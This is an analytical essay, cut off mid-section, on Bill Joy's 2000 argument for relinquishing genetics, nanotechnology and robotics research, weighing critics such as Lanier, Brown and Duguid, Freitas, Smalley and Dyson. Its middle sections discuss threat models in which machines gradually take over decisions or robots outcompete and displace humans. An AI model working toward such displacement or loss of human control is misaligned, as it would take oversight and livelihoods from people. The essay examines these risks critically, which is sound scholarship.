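# Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and the case for relinquishing dangerous research

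## Who Bill Joy is and how he came to write the essay

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a long essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy argued that the young fields of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics could destroy or replace humanity, and that scientists should therefore give up some lines of research. He called this "relinquishment". Other people had already warned about runaway technology, but few of them had built as much technology as Joy, who was then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had helped found.

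Joy studied engineering at the University of Michigan, where he programmed some early supercomputers, and started graduate school at Berkeley in the mid-1970s. There he wrote software, often all night, and sent it to people with similar machines: a version of the programming language Pascal for students, some additions to the operating system Unix, and vi, a text editor that programmers were still using, to his surprise, more than twenty years later. These pieces grew into Berkeley Unix, which so many people wanted that Joy never finished his doctorate. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, attributes its success to the way Berkeley gave the system away. Anyone could read the source code and improve it, and it became the standard in education and research, a spread Dixon calls "almost viral".

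In 1982 Joy left Berkeley, where his project had money but not enough office space, and joined the other founders of Sun. He worked on SPARC, a microprocessor design, and later on Java, a programming language, and Jini, a system for linking appliances and other devices over a network. He told Brent Schlender in *Joy After Sun* (2003) that he nearly left the company in 1987 and thought about leaving again in 1994. Between those years he moved to Aspen, Colorado, and started a small research laboratory for Sun. He became chief scientist in 1998. He also co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology.

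That record is most of the reason the essay became news. John Markoff (2000), who reported on it on 13 March, pointed out that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, while almost everyone in the computer industry expected the benefits of new technology to far outweigh the harms. Joy's alarm was harder than an outsider's to attribute to misunderstanding or disliking the machines. In a panel discussion, *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had prompted Joy's alarm, compared it to the financier George Soros coming out against capitalism. Engineers also responded to Joy's name. Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, urged the readers of two technical mailing lists to take a serious look at the essay, and introduced Joy, who was 45, as one of the great old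 men of the internet.

Joy's standing is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, and that he knew how fast chips improve and how often software fails. It is much weaker evidence about viruses or molecular machines, and Joy admitted that he came to the subject as a generalist. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people have always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, most commonly by claiming that the next generation is really different. An insider can make that mistake as easily as anyone else, so Joy needed to identify something that really was different this time.

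### From the hotel bar to the essay

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil both spoke at Telecosm, a conference that the technology writer George Gilder held at Lake Tahoe. Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, would soon publish *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. William Dembski (2021) recalls in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* that he moderated the conference's discussion of the book. By his summary, Kurzweil predicted that within about thirty years people would scan their brains, load them into computers and live on as programs, while those who refused would end up as something like pets.

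Joy had missed the discussion. Afterwards he was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness and had been on the panel, when Kurzweil came over and resumed his argument with Searle. Kurzweil held that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle held that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, also places Searle at the bar, and adds that he had expected his exchange with Searle to cause more controversy than the one with Joy. Joy passed over the question of consciousness, probably because it matters much less to someone whom a robot might push aside than to someone who plans to become one.

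Max More got this episode wrong in his reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More, the philosopher behind the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, wrote that Joy had listened to Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon. In Joy's own account, he listened to Kurzweil and Searle, and came across Moravec's views somewhat later, in a book forecasting that robots would eventually succeed humans.

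Joy was shaken when Kurzweil told him in the bar that sentient robots were near. He had heard talk of such robots before but had considered them science fiction, and Kurzweil had a record of building what he imagined. Kurzweil gave him part of the book in preprint, and reading it alarmed Joy more, because he felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. Kurzweil had tried to include them, though. He explained in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* that critics of his first book had complained that he neglected the dangers of technology, so he decided to focus on them in the new one.

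The passage in the book that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and described what happens to people once machines can do everything better. Joy began handing the book to friends, letting them read the passage and watching their reaction when they discovered who had written it. He soon showed them passages from Moravec too. Then he flew to Los Angeles to show the passages to Danny Hillis, who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines and whose knowledge of the physical and information sciences Joy respected more than anyone else's.

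Over dinner, Hillis responded quickly and mildly to the idea of people merging with robots, saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is only partly reassuring. Gradual change gives people time to notice a mistake and turn back, but it can still end badly, and in Kaczynski's passage people lose control because each step is small and comfortable. Hillis himself seemed content with where the changes would lead. Kurzweil's book quotes him as willing to take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. So Joy and his friend Hillis may have disagreed less about what was coming than about whether it was a problem.

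Up to this point Joy was mainly worried about robots. Nanotechnology had cheered him in the mid-1980s, when he read Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which described a future of abundance through control of matter at the atomic level. He concluded that he need not stay up all night solving problems that molecular machines would solve anyway. In 1989 he told a nanotechnology conference that scientists could not ignore the ethical issues. Physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon, and he moved to Colorado and turned to the software that became Java and Jini.

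In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He had expected Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, to hit physical limits around 2010. After Hasslacher's news, he thought it could continue for another thirty years, so that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. He judged that this would be enough power for the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

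Joy's story therefore depends heavily on a single piece of news, which made molecular machines look feasible and gave him reason to expect enough computing power for intelligent robots. If Hasslacher was too hopeful about molecular electronics, Joy's timetable for both loses support, though chips might keep improving by some other route.

Joy's essay appeared about a year and a half after the conversation in the bar. Kurzweil later remembered the gap as eight months, which makes the essay seem like a quicker reaction than it was.

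### The Kaczynski passage

Kaczynski was a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley. He killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, and then threatened more killings unless newspapers printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (Moen, 2019, *The Unabomber's Ethics*). Kurzweil quoted a passage from it and did not name its author until the next page, so that readers read the argument before they know whose it is.

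Kaczynski starts by supposing that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. Machines then do all the work, and he asks who would make the decisions.

In one scenario, Kaczynski imagines people gradually handing decisions over to machines because the machines make better ones. The machines never seize power, and no one formally surrenders it. Meanwhile society grows more complex, until no human can make the decisions that keep it running. People could still turn the machines off then, but they would depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide.

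If humans do keep control, Kaczynski argues, it will belong to a tiny elite, because an ordinary person may run his own car or computer but not the large systems. The elite will no longer need other people's labour, so everyone else will depend on its goodwill. A ruthless elite might kill them. A more humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out. A kindly one would keep them healthy and busy with hobbies, and would treat anyone who grew dissatisfied. These people might be happy, Kaczynski thinks, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

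Joy wrote only that he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He focused on the drift and made much less of the elite. He read the drift as a case of unintended consequences, like the overuse of antibiotics, which bred resistant bacteria, or the spraying of DDT, which bred resistant mosquitoes. He argued that changes in a complex system with a lot of feedback cascade in ways that are hard to predict.

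Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He also did not share Kaczynski's wish for revolutionaries to destroy factories and burn technical books. Joy denied being a Luddite and believed that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life.

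Joy was still criticised for quoting Kaczynski. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* reported that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the quotation, although Joy's thesis was about the risks of future technology. On a mailing list for Extropians, members of More's movement, John Clark (2000) wrote in the thread *Luddites are everywhere!* that he found it bizarre for Sun's chief scientist to express sympathy for Kaczynski's ideas, if not his methods. *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* calls the passage a "friendly reference to the Unabomber", which seems a stretch given what Joy wrote about him. But *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a disappointed message to the Extropians, reports 85 replies in *Wired*'s July issue, most of them favourable and many agreeing with the forebodings that Joy and Kaczynski shared.

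Some of the Extropians had a more careful complaint. Dan Fabulich argued that everyone shares some beliefs with a murderer, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow, but that Joy shared the beliefs that had helped to make Kaczynski a murderer. Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, went further, arguing that if humanity really is heading for destruction, a bombing campaign like Kaczynski's could look completely justified. This is a fair worry about what a belief might lead people to do, but it does not show that the belief is false. Justifying the bombing would also require further premises, for instance that it would work and that nothing gentler would.

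According to Moen, Kaczynski's further premises are ethical. Kaczynski treats the harms technology causes as grave but gives little weight to the harms it prevents, so he thinks people have nothing to lose by tearing down industrial society. Joy did not hold these views. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, who defend human enhancement, also share several of Kaczynski's worries, but they recommend research on the risks, stronger institutions and international cooperation.

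An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, regardless of who wrote it. The author's character matters when a claim rests on his testimony, but Kaczynski's passage reports nothing that only he could have observed, so a reader can check each step. Parts of the argument are open to doubt. Kaczynski moves from "humans keep control" to "a tiny elite keeps control" with little more support than the remark that this is how things already are. Moen adds that Kaczynski never shows why a technological future must end in either extinction or a tame, drugged contentment, and that such confidence is hard to reconcile with his own view that no society can predict its behaviour for long.

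A better objection to quoting Kaczynski, whether or not his arguments are sound, is that he used violence to get readers and every quotation gets him more. Moen takes this seriously, but answers that the ideas are already widely known and that the worst situation is one where people know them and nobody criticises them carefully. That defence only partly covers Joy, who condemned Kaczynski at length but did rather little to test his reasoning.

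### What Joy added, and the plan of the essay

Kaczynski's passage is only about intelligent machines, and its argument doesn't depend on machines building other machines. Joy's own case covers genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he grouped as GNR, counting intelligent machines as part of robotics. He thought self-replication set all three apart from earlier technologies. Self-replication is the ability of a thing, such as a virus or a hypothetical nanomachine, to make copies of itself that can copy themselves in turn. A bomb explodes only once, but if a replicator and all its descendants copy themselves every hour and nothing stops them, there are more than a billion after thirty hours.

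Joy knew a milder form of the problem from computer networks, where runaway copying can take down a machine or a whole service. He told Schlender that a programmer can accidentally turn a working loop of code into an exponential one by adding or deleting a single character. He feared that GNR could lead to the same kind of accident in the physical world.

The essay describes the worst that might come of each of the three fields: robots that displace people, an engineered plague, and "gray goo", runaway nanomachines that consume the living world. Joy then retells the making of the atomic bomb, which continued on its own momentum after Germany's defeat had removed its original purpose. He considers and rejects two remedies. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might well follow those who left. Defensive technologies, or shields, seem to him at least as dangerous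 as the technologies they are meant to stop. He proposes relinquishment instead, which he defines as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cites the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and he thinks enforcement would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and a code of conduct for scientists, similar to the Hippocratic oath.

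## Why Joy thought these technologies could end humanity

Joy makes two arguments for the danger and moves between them without much warning. The first is that a few malicious or careless people will be able to release things that copy themselves. The second is that robots will outcompete people at everything and leave them nothing to live on. These arguments need different evidence, and a good reply to one may not address the other.

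Joy did not number his premises, but the argument about weapons and accidents runs roughly like this:

1. The products of GNR can copy themselves, so a small release can become a large one.
2. Making them will take knowledge, but no rare raw materials and no large facilities.
3. Individuals and small groups will therefore hold destructive power that only states used to hold.
4. Companies compete to develop these technologies for profit, so development will go on unless someone stops it.

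Joy concluded that the world faces a new danger, which he called knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD). He contrasted it with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, raw materials that almost nobody could get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale work. Government laboratories developed all three, mostly for military use. Corporations, by contrast, were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) for customers, and the designs, unlike uranium, could be copied at no cost.

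The first premise is plainly true of genetics, since living things already reproduce, but it was a forecast for nanotechnology and robotics. Joy thought self-replication might be easier to achieve than people assumed, and cited an article by the biologist Stuart Kauffman about a chain of 32 amino acids that helps make copies of itself. Such a molecule is far less capable than a machine that could sustain itself on materials and energy from its surroundings.

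The second premise seems to me the weakest as Joy worded it. Knowledge is never quite enough, because people also need equipment and the skill to use it. Joy needed the more modest claim that the equipment will become cheap and common, which is plausible for some technologies and guesswork for others. His worry about accidents doesn't depend on this premise, since a well-funded company can have one too.

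John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, disputed the fourth premise. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they pointed to genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s and then ran into protests, boycotts and regulators. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the crops it had contaminated. Public opposition and regulation can therefore restrain commercial development. They only partly did so in this case, as American farmers now grow modified varieties on most of their corn and soybean land. Boycotts also wouldn't deter someone who wants a weapon, because that person doesn't depend on customers.

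### Robots that outcompete people

Joy thought competition could end humanity even without malice or an accident. He took this argument largely from Hans Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America. Ten million years ago, the sea separated North and South America, and marsupial versions of rats, deer and tigers lived in the south. After the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing came down from the north. By Moravec's account, they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

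Moravec thought that in a completely free market, people would die out because they could not afford to live. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond human reach. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by using taxes to support people in style on what robots produce. He expected humanity's main job in the 21st century to be keeping the robot industries cooperative by passing laws that require them to be "nice".

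The analogy is loose because people would own the robots, at least at first, whereas the marsupials did not own the placentals. Someone with land, or with shares in a robot company, would get richer as robots bid up the price of land. Moravec's squeeze would fall first on people who have only their labour to sell, which is close to the scenario in the Kaczynski passage where an elite no longer needs anyone else. The squeeze would reach the owners only if robots held property themselves or escaped their owners' control, and the price mechanism doesn't explain how either would happen.

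Joy's contribution was mostly the date for an intelligent robot, 2030, which he inferred from his forecast of computing power. This was an odd inference for him to draw, since he admitted that software was fragile and that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. Once an intelligent robot existed, he thought it was "only a small step" to a robot species, meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

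Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked this inference. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepted that a computer a million times faster might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, but he denied that software would keep up. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had needed about an hour to index his files. His new laptop was far faster, but the same job ran overnight.

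Lanier had several explanations. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. Parts of a computer improve at different rates, so the slow ones hold up the fast ones. Disks, for example, had grown faster than the connections to them. Large programs also fill up with old code that nobody dares to replace, and software is brittle, so it breaks before it bends. He also didn't expect software to overcome these problems by evolving, because in every example he knew, things that change fast can't change very much, such as germs, which adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to become owls.

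Joy and Lanier had both dealt with bad software throughout their careers, but they drew different lessons from it. Joy concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things, so the robotic future would probably go worse than its enthusiasts imagined. Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots. I don't think these views contradict each other. Unreliable software makes people less likely to succeed in building a very capable machine, but it also makes any such machine they do build more likely to do something nobody wanted.

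Lanier underestimated how much faster chips would help artificial intelligence. As an example of wishful thinking, he described someone who writes a neural network and waits for faster chips to make it clever enough to rewrite its own operating system. Large neural networks, trained with enormous amounts of computing power, now hold conversations and write working programs. But Lanier was right that Moore's law would not suffice "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", since researchers needed new ideas about how to build and train the networks before faster chips could help this much.

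Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, were more specific about what machines could not do, and AI can now do most of what they listed. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, that talking machines worked by avoiding the full complexity of human language, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning, language, common sense or social skills. AI systems now learn from huge collections of text and images and can talk about almost any subject. They also do much work that calls for judgement, which Brown and Duguid had treated as something only people could exercise. Common sense is harder to measure, and physical skill has advanced more slowly than language. Specialists at the time did not foresee this progress either. At a conference on humanoid robots at MIT in 2000, experts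 rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, and Brown and Duguid report that their collective answer was zero.

Their criticism of futurists' method has held up better. They said futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. Joy does this when he calls it a "small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species. A robot species would have to run and repair its own mines, chip factories and power stations, and today's AI depends on people for all of them.

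Selmer Bringsjord, a logician who also works on AI, thought the future might well be dark, but that Joy's reasoning about robots did not show this. He thought the danger lay in what some people would do with robots. He also objected that Joy and Moravec assume a person is software that could run in different bodies. That is a fair objection to the idea of downloading people into machines, but robots could displace people even if such downloading were impossible.

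Bringsjord also argued that minds are not computations. If they were, he reasoned, the world's best scientists would have built a machine with human mental powers after some number of years, but fifty years of trying had not produced one that could converse like a sharp toddler. Machines passed that standard some time ago, though he said his case against Joy did not rest on this argument. As far as intelligence goes, Joy's date of 2030 has held up much better than his critics expected, but nobody has built anything like the robot species he described.

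### Gray goo

An assembler, in Eric Drexler's sense, is a hypothetical molecular machine that builds things by putting atoms or molecules in place. If it can build anything, it can build another assembler. In a passage from *Engines of Creation*, quoted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Drexler imagined a replicator made of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms per second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If each copy also replicated, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, and one replicator would become more than 68 billion.

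Drexler added that they would weigh a ton in less than a day, and the arithmetic supports this. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. After 66 doublings, which take a little over 18 hours, that mass exceeds a ton. About 40 more doublings, taking another eleven hours, would use up the carbon in every living thing on Earth.

This calculation assumes that the replicators never run short of anything. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, studied their limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), a paper dated the same month as Joy's essay. He found that the replicators would have to eat living things, because ordinary rock contains little carbon and almost no usable energy. He then considered a replicator smaller than Drexler's, with about 70 million atoms, that could copy itself in 100 seconds. With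 no other limits, its descendants could convert the living world into more replicators in about two hours.

Distance slows the spread a little. Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres per second need about a month to cross the globe from a single site. Someone who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes, so distance protects much better against an accident than against an attack. Scarce elements also slow the goo. The designs Freitas examined contain a much higher proportion of sulfur than living things or rock do, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

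Waste heat is the most serious limit on how fast gray goo could spread. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators gives off about 100 megajoules, so if the goo worked too fast, the heat would destroy the biomass it feeds on. Goo slow enough to keep global warming to about 4°C, near the point at which he thought climatologists would notice at once, would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere.

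Those 20 months are how long gray goo would take if it spread slowly enough to avoid detection, and it could spread faster. Freitas also calculated that near the boiling point of water, the last doubling could take about twelve days. By his rule of thumb, the whole stage in which heat limits the pace lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, so goo that spread at this rate could finish in a bit over three weeks. People would certainly notice, but they would have very little time to respond.

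Peter McCluskey objected that goo could kill everything without converting all of it. It could turn a tenth of the nearby living matter into copies of itself and store the rest, which would release far less heat and let it spread perhaps ten times as fast. On the Extropians' mailing list, Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate but had several concerns about them. I think a reply to Finney made the more important point that Freitas could be right in every detail and there could still be no safe path to nanotechnology. Long before anyone could spread replicators throughout the biosphere, the same technology would produce better jet fighters and large numbers of nuclear weapons.

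Freitas differed from Joy most sharply over accidents. Joy wrote that gray goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". Freitas thought this highly unlikely, because a machine that can digest every kind of living matter would be very hard to design and would take either a long, deliberate effort or deliberate experiments in creating artificial life. This seems right to me, since a factory machine that ended up in a forest would mostly just stop working. If so, gray goo should be classed as a weapon, and the main question is who would want to build it.

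Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that no one could build an assembler. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would never arrive, and he gave two reasons, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold all the atoms involved, and there is no room for that many fingers. The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the assembler could not release them.

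*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters in which the two men debated this. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position reactive molecules so that they reacted correctly, and enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) also work without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and so cannot make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern technology. Drexler said that his factories would use no enzymes and would do their chemistry dry, with conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley doubted that this would work for more than a very few reactions, because pushing two molecules together does not guarantee the right reaction.

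Neither Smalley nor Drexler could point to an experiment that settled their dispute. Smalley gave good reasons to doubt Drexler's dry chemistry, but he didn't prove it impossible. Freitas and Merkle also observe that his two objections are to building things by mechanical positioning, not to self-replication. Bacteria already copy themselves. If Smalley was right, a self-copying nanomachine would have to be something like a living cell, with a cell's weaknesses, and the remaining danger would be biological.

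Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely within 20 years, or by about 2020. It did not happen, and nobody has built an assembler since. He also expected molecular electronics to mature quickly and become enormously lucrative before 2010. Instead, chipmakers kept shrinking ordinary silicon transistors, so computers continued to improve after 2010 without the technology that had changed Joy's mind.

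Drexler had moved away from replicators by then. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need them. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), his early work focused on self-replication because it took biology as its model, but small tools fixed in a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient. A machine taken out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Phoenix and Drexler still thought that someone could build a dangerous replicator, though it would be very difficult and there would be little incentive to do so, and that the law should forbid it. They worried more about ordinary weapons made with the new technology.

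Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, regretted that talk of "grey goo" had frightened people and crowded out serious discussion, including of strategic competition between countries. He had some interest in saying so, since the fear was bad for his field, but the engineering point does not depend on his word. A company that wants products has no reason to pay for a machine that can forage in the wild.

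### The White Plague

Genetics gets less space in the essay than robots or nanotechnology, although it fits Joy's premises best. He listed several worries about it, including modified crops and the chance that people might redesign themselves into unequal species, but he said his main concern was that genetic engineering gives people the power to create a "White Plague". The phrase comes from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and takes revenge with a new, highly contagious disease that kills widely but selectively. He remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy thought such a plague could come from an army, an accident or a terrorist.

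Nobody has to invent self-replication here, and natural epidemics have already shown what it can do. Joy offered little evidence, however, about how hard it would be for one person to make a new disease, and a novel is no help with that. (He took up the matter again in 2005, over the genome of the 1918 flu virus.)

Lanier thought this fear depended on cheap computing, because the lone madman would need software that could predict the effects of changes to DNA. He expected biology's software to remain a mess of incompatible programs, with tired researchers moving data between them by hand. That was a reasonable guess in 2000, but incompatible software is a poor safeguard now that AI systems can move much of the data.

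Brown and Duguid argued that nothing replicates independently of its surroundings. An invasive seaweed had spread along the coasts of France and California because it found a niche without predators. A virus that is too efficient kills its host and so loses its means of reproducing. People can also organise against a virus, as they have with hygiene, sanitary codes and the tracking of disease. The point about organisation is strong, but the one about efficiency is weaker because it explains which viruses last, and someone bent on mass murder may not care whether the virus lasts. Still, killing a great many people is very different from killing everyone, and Brown and Duguid were right that Joy moved quickly from one to the other.

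### Leslie's 30 percent

Joy took his estimate of the overall danger from the philosopher John Leslie. Citing Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World*, he wrote that Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. The figure comes right after Joy asks how much danger we face in "our time" from all of these technologies, so a reader will probably take it as the chance that GNR and nuclear weapons kill everyone fairly soon.

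Leslie thought humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries might be as high as 70 percent. If the risk were the same in every century, a 30 percent chance of extinction over that period would come to about 7 percent per century. That is still alarming, but well below what Joy's wording suggests. Leslie's estimate is also a personal judgement about many kinds of danger, so we can infer little from it about GNR in particular.

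Joy adds in an endnote that the risk is substantially higher if we accept the physicist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument." If humanity were to survive for a very long time and spread through the galaxy, people alive today would be among the earliest humans, perhaps in the first 0.001 percent. Carter thought we should be reluctant to believe that we are so exceptional, and should therefore raise our estimate of the chance that humanity ends early. But Leslie says in the passage Joy quotes that the argument produces no estimate by itself and is only a reason to revise one we already have. It therefore can't make up for a shortage of evidence about plagues or robots.

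Joy compared this estimate with Kurzweil's view that humanity has "a better than even chance of making it through", though the quotation he gives doesn't specify a time period. He rightly added that neither estimate includes the many horrible outcomes short of extinction, which an engineered plague is much more likely to cause than extinction itself.

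## The case for relinquishment and the replies to it

Joy rejected two other ways of surviving the danger before calling relinquishment the only realistic alternative he could see.

The first option was to leave Earth. Some people were proposing to colonise the galaxy with von Neumann probes, which would copy themselves as they travelled from star to star. Joy objected that most people would stay behind, and he thought the danger might follow those who left. The probes would also be self-replicating robots, one of the technologies he feared. But his objections don't apply equally to every danger. Intelligent robots could pursue people to another planet, whereas a virus could get there only if someone carried it. A colony would also still prevent extinction even if it saved very few people.

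The second option was to build shields. Joy's cautionary example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought local defences might, at vast expense, stop all but a few percent of the missiles, but considered a national shield nonsense. Clarke suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that developing it would also produce weapons far worse than missiles.

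Drexler had proposed protecting the biosphere from dangerous replicators with a shield of nanomachines that would act as a kind of immune system. Joy answered that nothing could prevent the shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere. That is a real risk, but animals sometimes get autoimmune diseases too and are still much better off with immune systems than without them. Joy then wrote that similar difficulties apply to robotics and genetic engineering, but didn't explain what they are. For genetics this looks wrong, since a vaccine is a shield that is usually far safer than the disease.

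Joy gave Walker a stronger reason in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published later in 2000. He said that attackers have the advantage because defence has to be perfect. A defender must stop every virus, including ones nobody has seen before. But defence has to be perfect only when a single failure is fatal. A warhead that gets through destroys a city at once, whereas doctors can still isolate patients and work on a vaccine after an outbreak begins.

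Joy's list of options also left out safety rules for laboratories and a policy of developing defences before the technologies that make them necessary. He mentioned government regulation only in an endnote, as the fallback if legal liability fails, and called it "not a comforting thought". Yet relinquishment, as he described it, would need government inspection on an enormous scale.

A bigger problem is that Joy held shields and relinquishment to different standards. He rejected shields partly because a single gap could be fatal, but so could a single laboratory that ignored a ban. If imperfect relinquishment is worth having because it lowers the risk, an imperfect shield may be too, and governments could pursue both.

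### The atomic bomb and biological weapons

Joy used the atomic bomb to show why people need to stop early. Shortly after Germany surrendered, some physicists at a meeting suggested that work on the bomb should perhaps end. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, argued for continuing so that the United Nations would know about atomic weapons before it was founded. Joy found this reason strange and thought the project more likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. The physicists went ahead with the test although they had earlier worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation had put that risk at three in a million.

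However, the United States was still at war with Japan, so the project still had a purpose even though it had lost its original one. Joy himself says that President Truman badly wanted to end the war quickly. This makes the bomb a less clear example of momentum than Joy suggests.

Later events fit Joy's warning better. Oppenheimer helped write a plan under which countries would hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United States presented a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, which never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 it and the United States had both tested hydrogen bombs. The plan was an early attempt at relinquishment, and it failed because the two countries did not trust each other. Joy thought his own time offered a better chance, since the Cold War was over and no enemy was forcing anyone to hurry.

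Joy cited biological weapons as evidence that relinquishment can succeed. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who later debated Joy, the biologist Matthew Meselson convinced his neighbour and friend Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the programme was a greater danger to the United States than any enemy was (The New York Review of Books, 2003). Meselson argued that it was hard to imagine the country wanting to use such weapons but easy to imagine terrorists getting hold of some. Britain soon gave up its weapons too, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them.

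The Soviet government was doing the opposite. Between 1969 and 1971, it decided to set up a large new programme that would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). One branch, code-named Ferment, worked on weapons against people, and another, Ekology, worked on weapons against animals and crops. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet effort by far the largest any nation has undertaken. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention, though Russian officials later denied it again.

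Joy did not mention any of this, although Yeltsin's admission was eight years old when he wrote. This history badly damages his example, because for about twenty years a government that had promised to give up biological weapons was secretly using one of his three technologies to improve them. The American decision still made sense, since Nixon's advisers thought the country was safer without the weapons whatever anyone else did, but that also made them easy to give up. A country that gave up much of genetics or nanotechnology would lose medicines and profits, and would worry far more about rivals who cheated.

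The United States also gave up its biological weapons while its biologists went on studying dangerous germs, partly for defence. The precedent therefore supports a much narrower kind of relinquishment than limiting what scientists may learn.

Dyson thought the convention was worth having even though the Soviet Union broke it, because it gives other countries legal grounds to complain and act. He also thought Joy had overlooked a precedent from the mid-1970s, when biologists had just learned to splice genes and Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a moratorium. By Dyson's account, experiments stopped everywhere for ten months while two international conferences worked out safety rules, which forbade the most dangerous experiments. Biologists had followed the rules ever since, and no serious health hazard had resulted in twenty-five years.

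This is better evidence for Joy's case than his own example, because scientists paused research before anyone was hurt. But the pause was short and required little of companies. "Everywhere" also probably did not include the Soviet weapons programme, which was taking up genetic engineering in the same years.

### Inspectors and oaths

Joy knew that a ban would need enforcement. He proposed inspections like those for biological weapons, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open their work to inspectors in return for new protections for their intellectual property. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

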